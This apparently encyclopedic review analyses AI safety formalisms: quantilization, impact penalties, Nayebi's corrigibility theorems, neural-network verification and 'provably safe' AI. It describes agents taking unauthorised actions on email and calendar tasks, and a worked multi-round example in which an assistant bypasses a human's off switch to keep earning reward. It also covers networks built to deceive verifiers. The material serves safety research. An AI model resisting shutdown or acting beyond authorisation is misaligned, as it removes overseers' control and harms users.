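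MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, reports the 1/q bound correctly. It warns that quantilization is "not a magic bullet" and mentions its dependence on the base distribution and its poor performance in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where the utility function omits benefits as well as harms. Suppose the omitted effects of the demonstrators' actions cause an average net loss of at most k, and no single action has an omitted benefit greater than c. The quantilizer's omitted loss is then at most k/q + c(1 − q)/q. With k = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if c = 0 but 99.1 if c = 1, because rare benefits may have offset serious harms in the demonstrators' average. If omitted benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation of the demonstrators has a guarantee.

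Carey's abstract claims that quantilization "outperforms baselines" on three simulated tasks. The body of the paper plainly reports more mixed results. The quantilizer beat a reinforcement-learning agent on all three tasks, but it clearly beat imitation, which was also a baseline, only on Hopper, a walking task, and only with q = 0.01. It did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including Video Pinball, the only task where the theorem's condition held.

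### Language-model agents

For language-model agents, researchers often use "side effect" to mean something the user did not authorise. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and counts actions such as changing the wrong object or contacting the wrong person. They occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks. Reachability would be a poor guide to these side effects, because an agent can easily delete a calendar entry it added without authorisation but cannot unsend an email that the user asked for.

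Some newer safeguards still use reversibility. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one called POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The paper also notes that a common standard for connecting models to tools lets providers label a tool "read-only" or "destructive", but treats these labels only as hints.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the AUP formula directly. They replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. After every decision, the system raises the penalty's weight if the action caused harm and lowers it slightly if it did not. Overman and Bayati prove that, after n decisions, the average loss is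 at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where α is the target, λ₀ the starting weight, η the size of the adjustments, and λ* a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. With α = 0.05, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and λ* = 1, the bound is vacuous after 10 decisions, 0.16 after 100 and 0.061 after 1,000.

Unlike the AUP convergence theorem, this result limits harm, and it holds for any sequence of situations. But it assumes that the default action is always harmless, that the system observes the loss after each decision, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from the default. The abstract mentions none of these conditions. It also says that bad outcomes will "remain below" the target, whereas the theorem allows them to exceed it temporarily. In a text-adventure game with a target of 5%, the violation rate over 100 decisions was 6.2%. In coding tests, weaker overseers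 also kept a stronger agent's violations close to the target.

The system becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, a serious limitation if a single mistake could be irreversible. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

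## A 2025 framework for provably corrigible agents

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University combined the off-switch game with an impact penalty in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The design aims to meet five requirements for corrigibility that Nate Soares and three colleagues proposed in 2015. They require an agent to shut down when asked, never stop people from asking, never seek its own shutdown, build only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise do its task.

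Earlier proposals met only some of these requirements. In slides for a January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi noted that a large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty for resisting shutdown, and that an agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown may build successors that resist it. Nayebi's solution scores the agent on four kinds of safe behaviour as well as on its task, with weights so uneven that no task reward can make up for a safety failure.

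### Five terms in one sum

The setting is Garber and colleagues' version of the game, in which the human and the assistant each know things the other doesn't. Nayebi also lets the assistant send a message. The assistant has the usual three options: acting at once, shutting itself down, or waiting for the human's decision. The example weights here are invented, for a task worth between −1 and 1:

| Term | Score | Example weight |
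|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down | 220 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, down to −1 | 120 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 110 |
| Low impact | 0 for no impact, down to −1 | 100 |
| Task | What the outcome is worth to the human, from −B to B | 1 |

The fourth term is attainable utility preservation, adapted to an assistant that has beliefs about the state of the world but cannot see all of it. Nayebi calls the weighting lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. If w₁ to w₅ are the weights in descending order, and c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero, Theorem 1 requires

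- w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B × w₅
- w₃ > w₄/2 + B × w₅
- w₄ > 2B × w₅ / c

The example weights satisfy all three when B and c are 1. If the assistant waits but lies, has the maximum impact and gets the worst task result, it scores 220 − 110 − 100 − 1 = 9. If it acts at once but does everything else perfectly, it scores −220 + 110 + 1 = −109. The lowest score for waiting is therefore higher than the highest score for acting at once, which is the main step in the proof that the assistant always waits.

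The conclusion is close to the premise, because the top term directly rewards the assistant for waiting. Nayebi's assistant would wait even if the human answered at random, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game waits only when it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome. The theorem's contribution is to work out how large the reward must be.

The assistant obeys the human's answer because the rules of the game give it no further move once the human chooses "off". Orseau and Armstrong made a similar assumption about their override.

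### What the payment buys

Rewarding an agent for deferring makes its deference much more robust. Human error, overconfidence and unequal information can each undermine the ordinary off-switch result, but Theorem 1's conclusion about waiting holds for any human and any division of information.

In Garber and colleagues' example of deleting files, Nayebi's assistant, with weights adjusted for the larger stakes, always waits. Waiting does not reduce the pair's payoff if the assistant can tell the human which type of code it has and the impact term does not discourage it from doing so. If it cannot, waiting lowers their average payoff by 0.75, which may be worth accepting to keep a person in charge.

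However, the truthfulness term checks statements against the real state of the world, part of which the assistant cannot see. With the example weights, a false statement lowers the score by 220, while the task's contribution differs by at most 2 between any two messages. Leaving impact aside, the assistant will therefore stay silent if a useful statement has more than about a 0.9% chance of being false.

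The impact term causes a more serious problem. According to Theorem 1, the best policy has no impact penalty, and the proof in the July 2025 version assumes that some truthful message always achieves this. But if the human approves moving a crate, and one of the auxiliary goals concerns the crate's position, no message can undo that impact. Since low impact outranks the task, the assistant may prefer a truthful message that leads the human to refuse. A designer could avoid this by leaving the crate out of the auxiliary goals, but the impact term would then offer less protection against unwanted changes.

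An assistant that waits for a human's approval can still produce a bad result, as Nayebi proves with an example. If an action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible assistant produces an outcome worth −2. Nayebi's guarantee that the assistant defers holds even if the human is careless, but the guarantee that the human benefits on average requires two more assumptions. "Vigilance" means that the human switches the assistant off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown, given what the human knows. "Caution" means that shutdown is worth at least 0 on average.

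### Still a single reward

Nayebi motivates the separate terms with an impossibility result. Proposition 1 states that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet all five requirements in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can take an action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.

The five-term assistant also maximises a single number, the weighted sum. The published version, from February 2026, acknowledges this and says that the gaps between the weights avoid the impossibility result. The gaps alone can't do this, because the constant can be larger than any fixed weights, so an assistant that counted the replaced rewards would still gain by tampering. Theorem 1 avoids the problem because its game doesn't include tampering as an action. The published version also suggests hard-coding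 the assistant's values and penalising changes to them, but a penalty inside the sum also has a fixed maximum, which the constant can exceed.

This weakens the abstract's contrast with methods that train models on human feedback, which, in its words, "merge all norms into one learned scalar". A real difference remains because the designer in Nayebi's framework chooses the weights deliberately and can calculate which trade-offs those weights rule out.

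### Many rounds

Theorem 3 extends the game to T rounds and allows for errors in learning and planning. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility for this longer game has four parts, but the five terms do only some of the work:

| Requirement | What secures it |
|---|---|
| The assistant shuts down on request | The rules, which stop it if either player chooses "off" |
| It does not interfere with the switch or gradually weaken human control | The payment for waiting, plus an assumption in the proof about gradual loss |
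| Its copies and successors are corrigible | The definition of copying, which passes on all five terms |
| It otherwise pursues the task | The task term |

The abstract's claim about "self-spawning agents" depends on the assumption that the assistant cannot build a successor with different values. A designer could reasonably try to enforce this, but the theorem does not show how.

A game with many rounds also gives the assistant a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the current supervisor will switch the assistant off if it waits, while the next supervisor will approve everything. Waiting earns a deference score of 220 only once, because after shutdown the assistant takes none of the listed actions, and the definition gives anything else a score of 0. Acting at once loses 220 but keeps the assistant running, so it can earn 220 for deferring in every later round. With a discount factor γ of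 0.9 and the other terms equal, acting is worth about −220 + 220 × 9 = 1,760 in a long game, compared with 220 for waiting, so the assistant bypasses the human.

Increasing the deference weight does not help, because it increases both sides equally. In a long game of this kind, the assistant bypasses the human whenever γ exceeds 2/3. Theorem 3 excludes such cases by limiting how much the future can matter. For each of three safety failures (not waiting, lying and having an impact), it defines a margin, the least the assistant gains in the current round by avoiding that failure. The margins are 118, 118 and 98 in the example. Each must exceed

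2M × γ/(1 − γ),

where M is the largest total score possible in one round, here 551. This expression is the most that a single choice could change the assistant's score in all later rounds.

The condition allows only very impatient agents:

1. The margin for low impact is c × w₄ − 2B × w₅. Since c is at most 1, this is less than w₄.
2. The largest score M is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + B × w₅. The first three weights are all larger than w₄, so M is more than 4w₄.
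3. The condition therefore requires w₄ > 8w₄ × γ/(1 − γ), which is true only if γ is below 1/9.

At that limit, all future rounds together count for only one-eighth as much as the present round. Also accounting for the margin for waiting lowers the limit to 1/11.

The appendix of the July 2025 version gives a limit of 1/3 for the discount factor. It suggests meeting the condition for low impact by raising w₄, but does not account for the resulting increase in M, since the three larger weights must rise too. For higher discount factors, it recommends clipping the rewards. Clipping the task reward does not change the limit of 1/9, which holds even if the task is worth almost nothing. Clipping the total score to between −M and M does not make the argument work at γ = 1/2 or above, because no choice can then gain more than 2M in the current round, and the bound on later changes is at least 2M.

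The published version states Theorem 3 with the same definitions, so the limit still applies. It adds a way to round up small impact penalties, but this does not help because the calculation already assumes the most favourable value of c.

Nayebi responded to a related concern by arguing that discounting does not weaken the safety terms, because each is a one-round test that waiting always passes. That is true while the game continues, but shutdown ends the rewards. If the assistant kept receiving credit for deference after shutdown, the incentive in the example with two supervisors would disappear, and a theorem about more patient agents might be possible. Theorem 3 as published does not include that change.

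### Small errors and late rounds

If the margins are large enough, Theorem 3 bounds the probability that the assistant fails at least once in T rounds. The bound is

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

Here ε combines the learning and planning errors, measured in units of reward, and C becomes smaller as the margins grow. A failure means acting without approval, self-shutdown, lying or any impact penalty. The bound grows in proportion to the error but exponentially with the number of rounds. With the example weights and γ = 0.05, C is about 0.058, which gives these limits:

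| Rounds | Error multiplier (the sum in brackets) | Largest ε that guarantees at most a 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 421 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | about 540 billion | about 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

For ten rounds, the multiplier is about 2.6 billion at a discount factor of 1/11. A higher discount factor reduces it, but it is still about 436 million at 1/9.

These enormous numbers reflect a weakness in the assumption about planning. Theorem 3 assumes only that the assistant's total discounted score is close to the best possible. With γ = 0.05, a mistake in the tenth round lowers that score by about two trillionths as much as the same mistake in the first. An assistant could therefore misbehave every time it reached the tenth round and still be almost optimal overall. A more useful theorem would require the assistant to be nearly optimal from each round onwards.

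The printed proof also has a small gap. When comparing the assistant with a corrected version of itself, the proof subtracts the largest possible change in future rewards in full, then treats that amount as if it were multiplied by the probability of a mistake. The multiplication is justified because the two versions have different futures only when the original makes the mistake, so the gap is easy to repair and does not change the bound.

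Theorem 2, the single-round result that allows for errors, is much more useful. With the example weights, it guarantees a failure probability of at most 2.7% when the combined error is 1. The guarantee becomes very weak only when Nayebi extends it over time.

### Loss of control and net benefit

To represent a gradual loss of oversight, Nayebi adds a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1. Provided that none of the listed failures occurs, Theorem 3 says that the probability of the meter rising above a level λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). The highest possible level is 1, which gives the smallest bounds:

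- 0.61 for one round
- 0.95 for ten rounds
- 0.995 for 100 rounds

The probability in the theorem is "strictly bounded away from 1", which is correct but barely reassuring. In the calculation, the meter can move by as much as 1 per round. If designers could show that it moves by at most 0.01 per round, the same method would give a very small probability even over 100 rounds.

The proof also assumes that the assistant's actions never raise the meter on average. The five terms don't enforce this, and the published version says the meter is not rewarded. Suppose the assistant waits and tells the truth, its actions incur no impact penalty, and in every round the human approves an action that raises the meter by 0.1. None of the listed failures has occurred, but the meter reaches 1 after ten rounds unless chance movements delay it.

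Taken literally, the assumptions make the bound trivial. The meter starts at 0, cannot go below 0 and never rises on average, so it must stay at 0.

The abstract further says that Theorem 3 bounds safety failures "while still ensuring net human benefit". In the longer game, net benefit means the value of what the assistant does minus the value of shutting it down at the start. Let g be the lowest expected task value in any round without a safety failure. Theorem 3 guarantees a net benefit of at least 0 if ε is no greater than a fraction whose numerator is

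(g − B) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)).

No task value can exceed B, so g − B is never positive. If g is less than B, the guarantee fails even when the assistant makes no errors. If g equals B, the numerator is 0, so ε must be 0. The theorem therefore guarantees a net benefit only if the assistant achieves the maximum task value in every safe round and learns and plans perfectly. The published version notes that the condition requires g ≥ B. It does not mention that g can never exceed B or that the permitted error is therefore zero.

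With B = 1, γ = 0.05 and ten rounds, an error-free assistant that achieves 0.9 in every round has a guaranteed net benefit of only −0.105. The guarantee is negative because the proof allows immediate shutdown to have been worth the maximum. The "caution" assumption requires shutdown to be worth at least 0 but sets no upper limit. If shutdown were worth exactly 0, the same method would guarantee a positive benefit for a useful assistant with a small enough failure probability. The flaw can therefore probably be fixed, but the abstract's claim is much stronger than the published theorem.

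### From "implementable" to "formal"

In the July 2025 abstract, Nayebi called the design "the first implementable framework for corrigibility", then changed this to "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game" in the November 2025 revision. The new wording is better because it names the model and no longer suggests that engineers could build the system now. "Complete" is still too strong for a multi-round result that assumes corrigible successors and very impatient agents.

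The July version proposed ways to estimate each term in a language model. For deference, it suggested using the probability that the model produces a stop token, which marks the end of its output. But a model that stops writing has not necessarily asked for permission, and one that asks may act without waiting for an answer. For truthfulness, it suggested factual tests such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But the theorem requires every statement to be true of the assistant's actual situation.

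Nayebi also dropped the July abstract's closing claim that the remaining challenge was "the ordinary ML task of data coverage and generalization". Machine-learning researchers usually measure average error on data like the training data, but Theorems 2 and 3 limit the error in every possible history. All versions of the abstract obscure this difference by referring to "mean-squared error". If a learned reward is wrong by 100 in one of a million equally likely histories and correct in the rest, its mean-squared error is 0.01. Using 0.01 as the learning error in Theorem 2, with the example weights and perfect planning, would give a failure probability of at most 0.1%. The correct learning error is 100, which gives a bound of 10.9, and this is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1. An assistant that searches for high rewards may be especially likely to find the history where the estimate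 is wrong.

Neither the July version nor the published one reports any experiments. The published version says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and leaves methods for learning the five terms to future work. A first experiment could be to train agents on the weighted sum in a small gridworld and check whether they still wait when the discount factor is 0.9.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, a later paper presented at ICML 2026, states that no goals in the existing literature are both corrigible and competitive with alternatives. This is compatible with Theorem 1, since an assistant that needs approval for every action will often do less than one that does not. The paper proposes an agent that predicts the reward it would get for each action if it could reject changes to its goal without penalty. The agent then chooses the action with the highest predicted reward but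 doesn't actually reject any changes. This method also relies on agents that do not plan far ahead, but the paper makes that an explicit part of the design.

Nayebi's paper seems to have received no university announcement or news coverage, so most of the public claims about it are Nayebi's own. In the January 2026 slides, Nayebi says that lexicographic weighting gives "the first formal guarantees of corrigibility" for both single and multiple rounds. Nayebi's profile on the Future of Life Institute's website describes the value set as one for corrigibility "in the off-switch game to ensure human control". The phrase "in the off-switch game" is an important qualification, because the human's "off" always works in that game.

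## What a "verified" neural network has been verified to do

Nayebi's theorems describe an idealised assistant that nobody has built. Researchers in neural-network verification prove properties of particular trained networks, using their actual weights. These proofs are much closer to real software, but they usually establish something narrower than the word "verified" suggests.

### Local robustness

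Researchers check local robustness more often than any other property. They take one input, such as a photo, and a radius δ, which is the most that each number in the input may change. The network is locally robust at that input if no permitted change alters the label it gives. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls such a network δ-locally-robust at the input.

Testing cannot settle this because there are too many photos to try. A 32 by 32 pixel colour photo contains 3,072 numbers. If each may move up or down by up to two brightness levels out of 255, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ permitted photos.

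### Bound propagation with two neurons

Verifiers avoid checking inputs one at a time by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron could take. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. (The paper describes this output as always identical to the input. By its equations the output is the absolute value of x, but the worked example uses only inputs from 0 to 1, where the two agree.)

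Suppose the network raises an alarm when its output exceeds 0.8. At x = 0.2 the output is 0.2, so there is no alarm. Bound propagation gives these results for three radii:

| Radius | Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Bound on output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Proved: no alarm |
| 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 1.0 | Unknown |
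| 0.7 | −0.5 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.4 | Unknown |

The bounds always contain the true range, though they may be wider than it. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if this overestimate satisfies a property, the network itself must satisfy it too.

At radius 0.5, the upper bound of 1.0 is too high because it adds the largest value of each neuron, although the two are never positive together. The verifier can fix this by splitting the problem at x = 0. The output is at most 0.7 when x is at least 0, and at most 0.3 when x is negative. Neither case triggers the alarm, so the network is robust at this radius. The network is not robust at radius 0.7, because x = 0.9 gives an output of 0.9, which triggers the alarm.

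### Complete, incomplete and probabilistic methods

An incomplete method may return "unknown", while a complete method keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. This can take a very long time, because a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case.

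The Reluplex algorithm is complete in principle. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and splits on a neuron only after repeated attempts to avoid splitting. In the paper's experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and two colleagues proved a tight guarantee in 2019, takes a probabilistic approach. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the leading label wins with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change to the input smaller than

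σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is its ordinary straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The theorem is exact, but for a large network p must be estimated by sampling, so the user accepts a small chance, often 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong. The method works on large networks because it only has to run them. Its certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network.

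### The aircraft-collision networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 hidden neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, with the lowest score being best: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

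The researchers checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3. For a close intruder ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" never scores best | 42 | All proved |
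| 4. The same for a slower intruder ahead and moving away | 42 | All proved |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. The network gives the expected advisory in one region | 1 each | All proved |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

In total, they proved 130 of 171 cases and found violations in 36. They judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Finding the violation of property 8 was arguably as useful as any of the proofs, because it exposed a real fault, which they planned to correct by retraining.

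None of the ten properties rules out a collision. Property 3 comes closest. It covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the two aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet or pass in less than a second. A strong turn of 3° per second would move an aircraft sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. The property would also hold if the network advised turning the wrong way. A proof about collisions would need a model of how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that to future work.

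Katz and colleagues' abstract is accurate, claiming only that they proved "properties of networks" much larger than earlier methods could handle. The introduction is less precise, giving as one example of a proved property that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. They proved this for only two networks, each in a limited region. For 35 networks, they found cases where "clear of conflict" scored worst even though the intruder was distant and slow.

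Later papers summarized the result even more briefly. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as "successfully applied" to a real-world family of networks. A follow-up from the same project, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), describes using it "to verify safety properties" of a controller. That phrase is technically correct, because in formal verification a safety property is any statement that some specified thing never happens, but most readers would take it to mean that the aircraft are safe.

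The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Reluplex had needed about 110 hours for property 1 alone. The three tools' 100% score includes 47 questions on which they found that the network violates the property.

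### What a certificate leaves out

A network that labels every photo "cat" is perfectly robust at every radius. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network provably labels correctly everywhere within the radius. One network in the 2026 competition labels 83.5% of a standard set of test photos correctly, but its certified accuracy is 66.0% at a radius of 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for a radius of 8/255, labels 57.2% of them correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

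These percentages describe only the test photos and guarantee nothing about the next photo a user uploads, although a verifier could check that one too. Katz and colleagues likewise tested the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. They also defined a global version that covers all inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

The radius may also have little to do with the changes that occur in practice. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, criticises many robustness methods for relying on "narrow and artificial threat models" and notes that real disturbances to a camera image include rain and fog. One competition benchmark tests robustness to camera movement, but only to tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

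### "Verified", "certified" and "guarantee"

In the competition's results, the column headed "Verified" includes answers that are not proofs. The tool SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The results list 115 ACAS Xu properties as verified by SobolBox. On an image-generation benchmark, two of its answers were wrong.

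A "certified" result can also rest partly on testing. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, keeps predicting the same next word after small changes to its input. The method widens its bounds by a safety multiplier. Doubling the bounds removed every error found by sampling, but reduced the share of certified cases from 54% to 40% at one radius. This is good evidence that the wider bounds are reliable on the samples tested, but a proven bound would not need a multiplier chosen by sampling.

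*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) makes the strongest claim in its abstract, "the first formal guarantees for mechanistic interpretability of large language models". Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers often train a simpler network to imitate part of the model, then check which of the simpler network's features are active. Ladner and Althoff prove upper limits on how much such a network can differ from the part it imitates when someone paraphrases the input.

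Because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", each proof covers a single layer and starts from a region built around the internal states that paraphrases produce. The guarantee therefore does not cover how the whole model processes a paraphrase from input to output.

The abstract also says that a new training method tightens the limits, "restoring a feature-level interpretation that safety auditors can act on". In the main experiment, the method reduced the proven difference by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 under paraphrase, too few for an auditor to do much with. The paper acknowledges that this is not a substantial improvement and suggests that the model itself is fragile, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

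### Real numbers and rounded ones

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In double precision with the default rounding rule, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that runs many operations in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

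Katz and colleagues write in their abstract that Reluplex works "without making any simplifying assumptions", meaning that it does not fix neurons in advance as some earlier methods did. In the body of the paper, they explain that they used floating-point arithmetic for speed and that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness, so Reluplex could report a false property as proved.

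In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images at which a complete verifier had declared a network robust, although the running software gave a different label to another image within the permitted distance. They concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding provides no safety guarantee against malicious inputs.

Five years later, in *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved more generally that a verifier can be sound for the exact network, because it handles its own rounding correctly, and still be unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks that behave well in the exact model but badly in a particular computing environment, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the difference.

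Rounding errors in an ordinary network are tiny, so they matter mainly for inputs on the edge of the proven region. The 2025 networks are more worrying, but someone has to design them to deceive. The risk is therefore greatest when a buyer uses a verifier to decide whether to trust a supplier's network, a situation Jia and Rinard also describe.

The developers of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, say it accounts for rounding on ordinary processors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point rounding directly. Szász and colleagues pointed to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound, but knew of no sound method for cases where the order of operations varies unpredictably.

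The competition's organisers also changed their rules in 2026. They had allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample can now overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the exact specification in a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on other software.

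### The 2026 competition

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, or 93.8%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The percentage depends on which problems people submit. Some submitters removed easy cases, and one benchmark of small text classifiers supplies almost a third of the total.

Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck, one from the winner, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

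These counts probably miss some errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a set of 200 problems about vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proving every property, while α,β-CROWN reported proving 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, but this set is a poor test of whether its proofs are right, because the proposers had already removed most cases with counterexamples. It would be better if each tool output a proof that a separate program could check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and the organisers still describe it as a longer-term goal.

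The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Most benchmarks use networks with fewer than four million parameters. The vision transformers, the closest in design to language models, have at most 76,000. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest competition network and over two million times as many as the transformers. Leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their best models.

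*Science of Safe AI* names scalability as a serious problem for formal verification and adds that verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Unlike a limit on pixel changes, "gives no harmful medical advice" is not easy to write as an inequality.

The benchmark of text classifiers shows how much researchers have to simplify such a goal. One of its two networks deals with medical questions, and the other detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each has about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns every sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found violations in the other 662. The proofs do not cover the language model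 that produces the numbers, any paraphrase that falls outside the box, or the chatbot that would answer the user.

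## Guaranteed safe AI and "provably safe" systems

A proof about a neural network's outputs does not cover what happens when a machine acts on them. Proving that requires a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Two papers propose basing AI safety on such proofs. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. It defines a family of approaches and grades them by how much safety each would offer. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the "Reluplex" paper.

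The main statements in these papers are of very different kinds:

| Statement | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever holds in every situation that a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms | Tegmark and Omohundro | Theorem (Gödel's completeness theorem) |
| Provably safe AGI will "soon be technically feasible" | Tegmark and Omohundro | Forecast |
| Proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI | Tegmark and Omohundro | Informal argument from Gödel's theorem |
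| A guaranteed safe system has a quantitative guarantee produced by a world model, a specification and a verifier | Dalrymple and colleagues | Definition |
| If the world model errs with probability at most ε per step, a proven property holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ | Dalrymple and colleagues | Simple theorem, in a footnote |
| Such guarantees could plausibly be feasible for competitive AI systems | Dalrymple and colleagues | Forecast |

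### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would check the proof and block any program without one. An untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. One checker they mention is only 300 lines of Python.

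That part of the proposal is sound, but the argument that no other approach will work is weaker. They reason from Gödel's theorem that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful enough AGI may find that way. This is correct for a closed machine described down to the last bit, since one could in principle check every state. Without a complete description, the theorem implies only that some situation consistent with the axioms violates the property, and that situation may not be the real one. If all we know about a lock is that it has a four-digit code, we can't prove that the code isn't 0000, but it doesn't follow that the code is 0000. An AGI would affect people, weather and biology, and nobody has complete axioms for these.

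Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could in theory be safe without a written proof. They answer that an adversary can fake evidence but not a proof. This is a good reason to want proofs where we can get them, but it does not justify the paper's subtitle, "the only path to controllable AGI". They are also inconsistent in the text, calling the approach "likely the only way to avoid existential risk" in one place and saying it "may be the only guaranteed solution" in another. A year later, in a paper with Dalrymple, they acknowledged that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. The alternative they describe, extracting an understandable policy from a neural network and proving things about that policy directly, still requires a proof.

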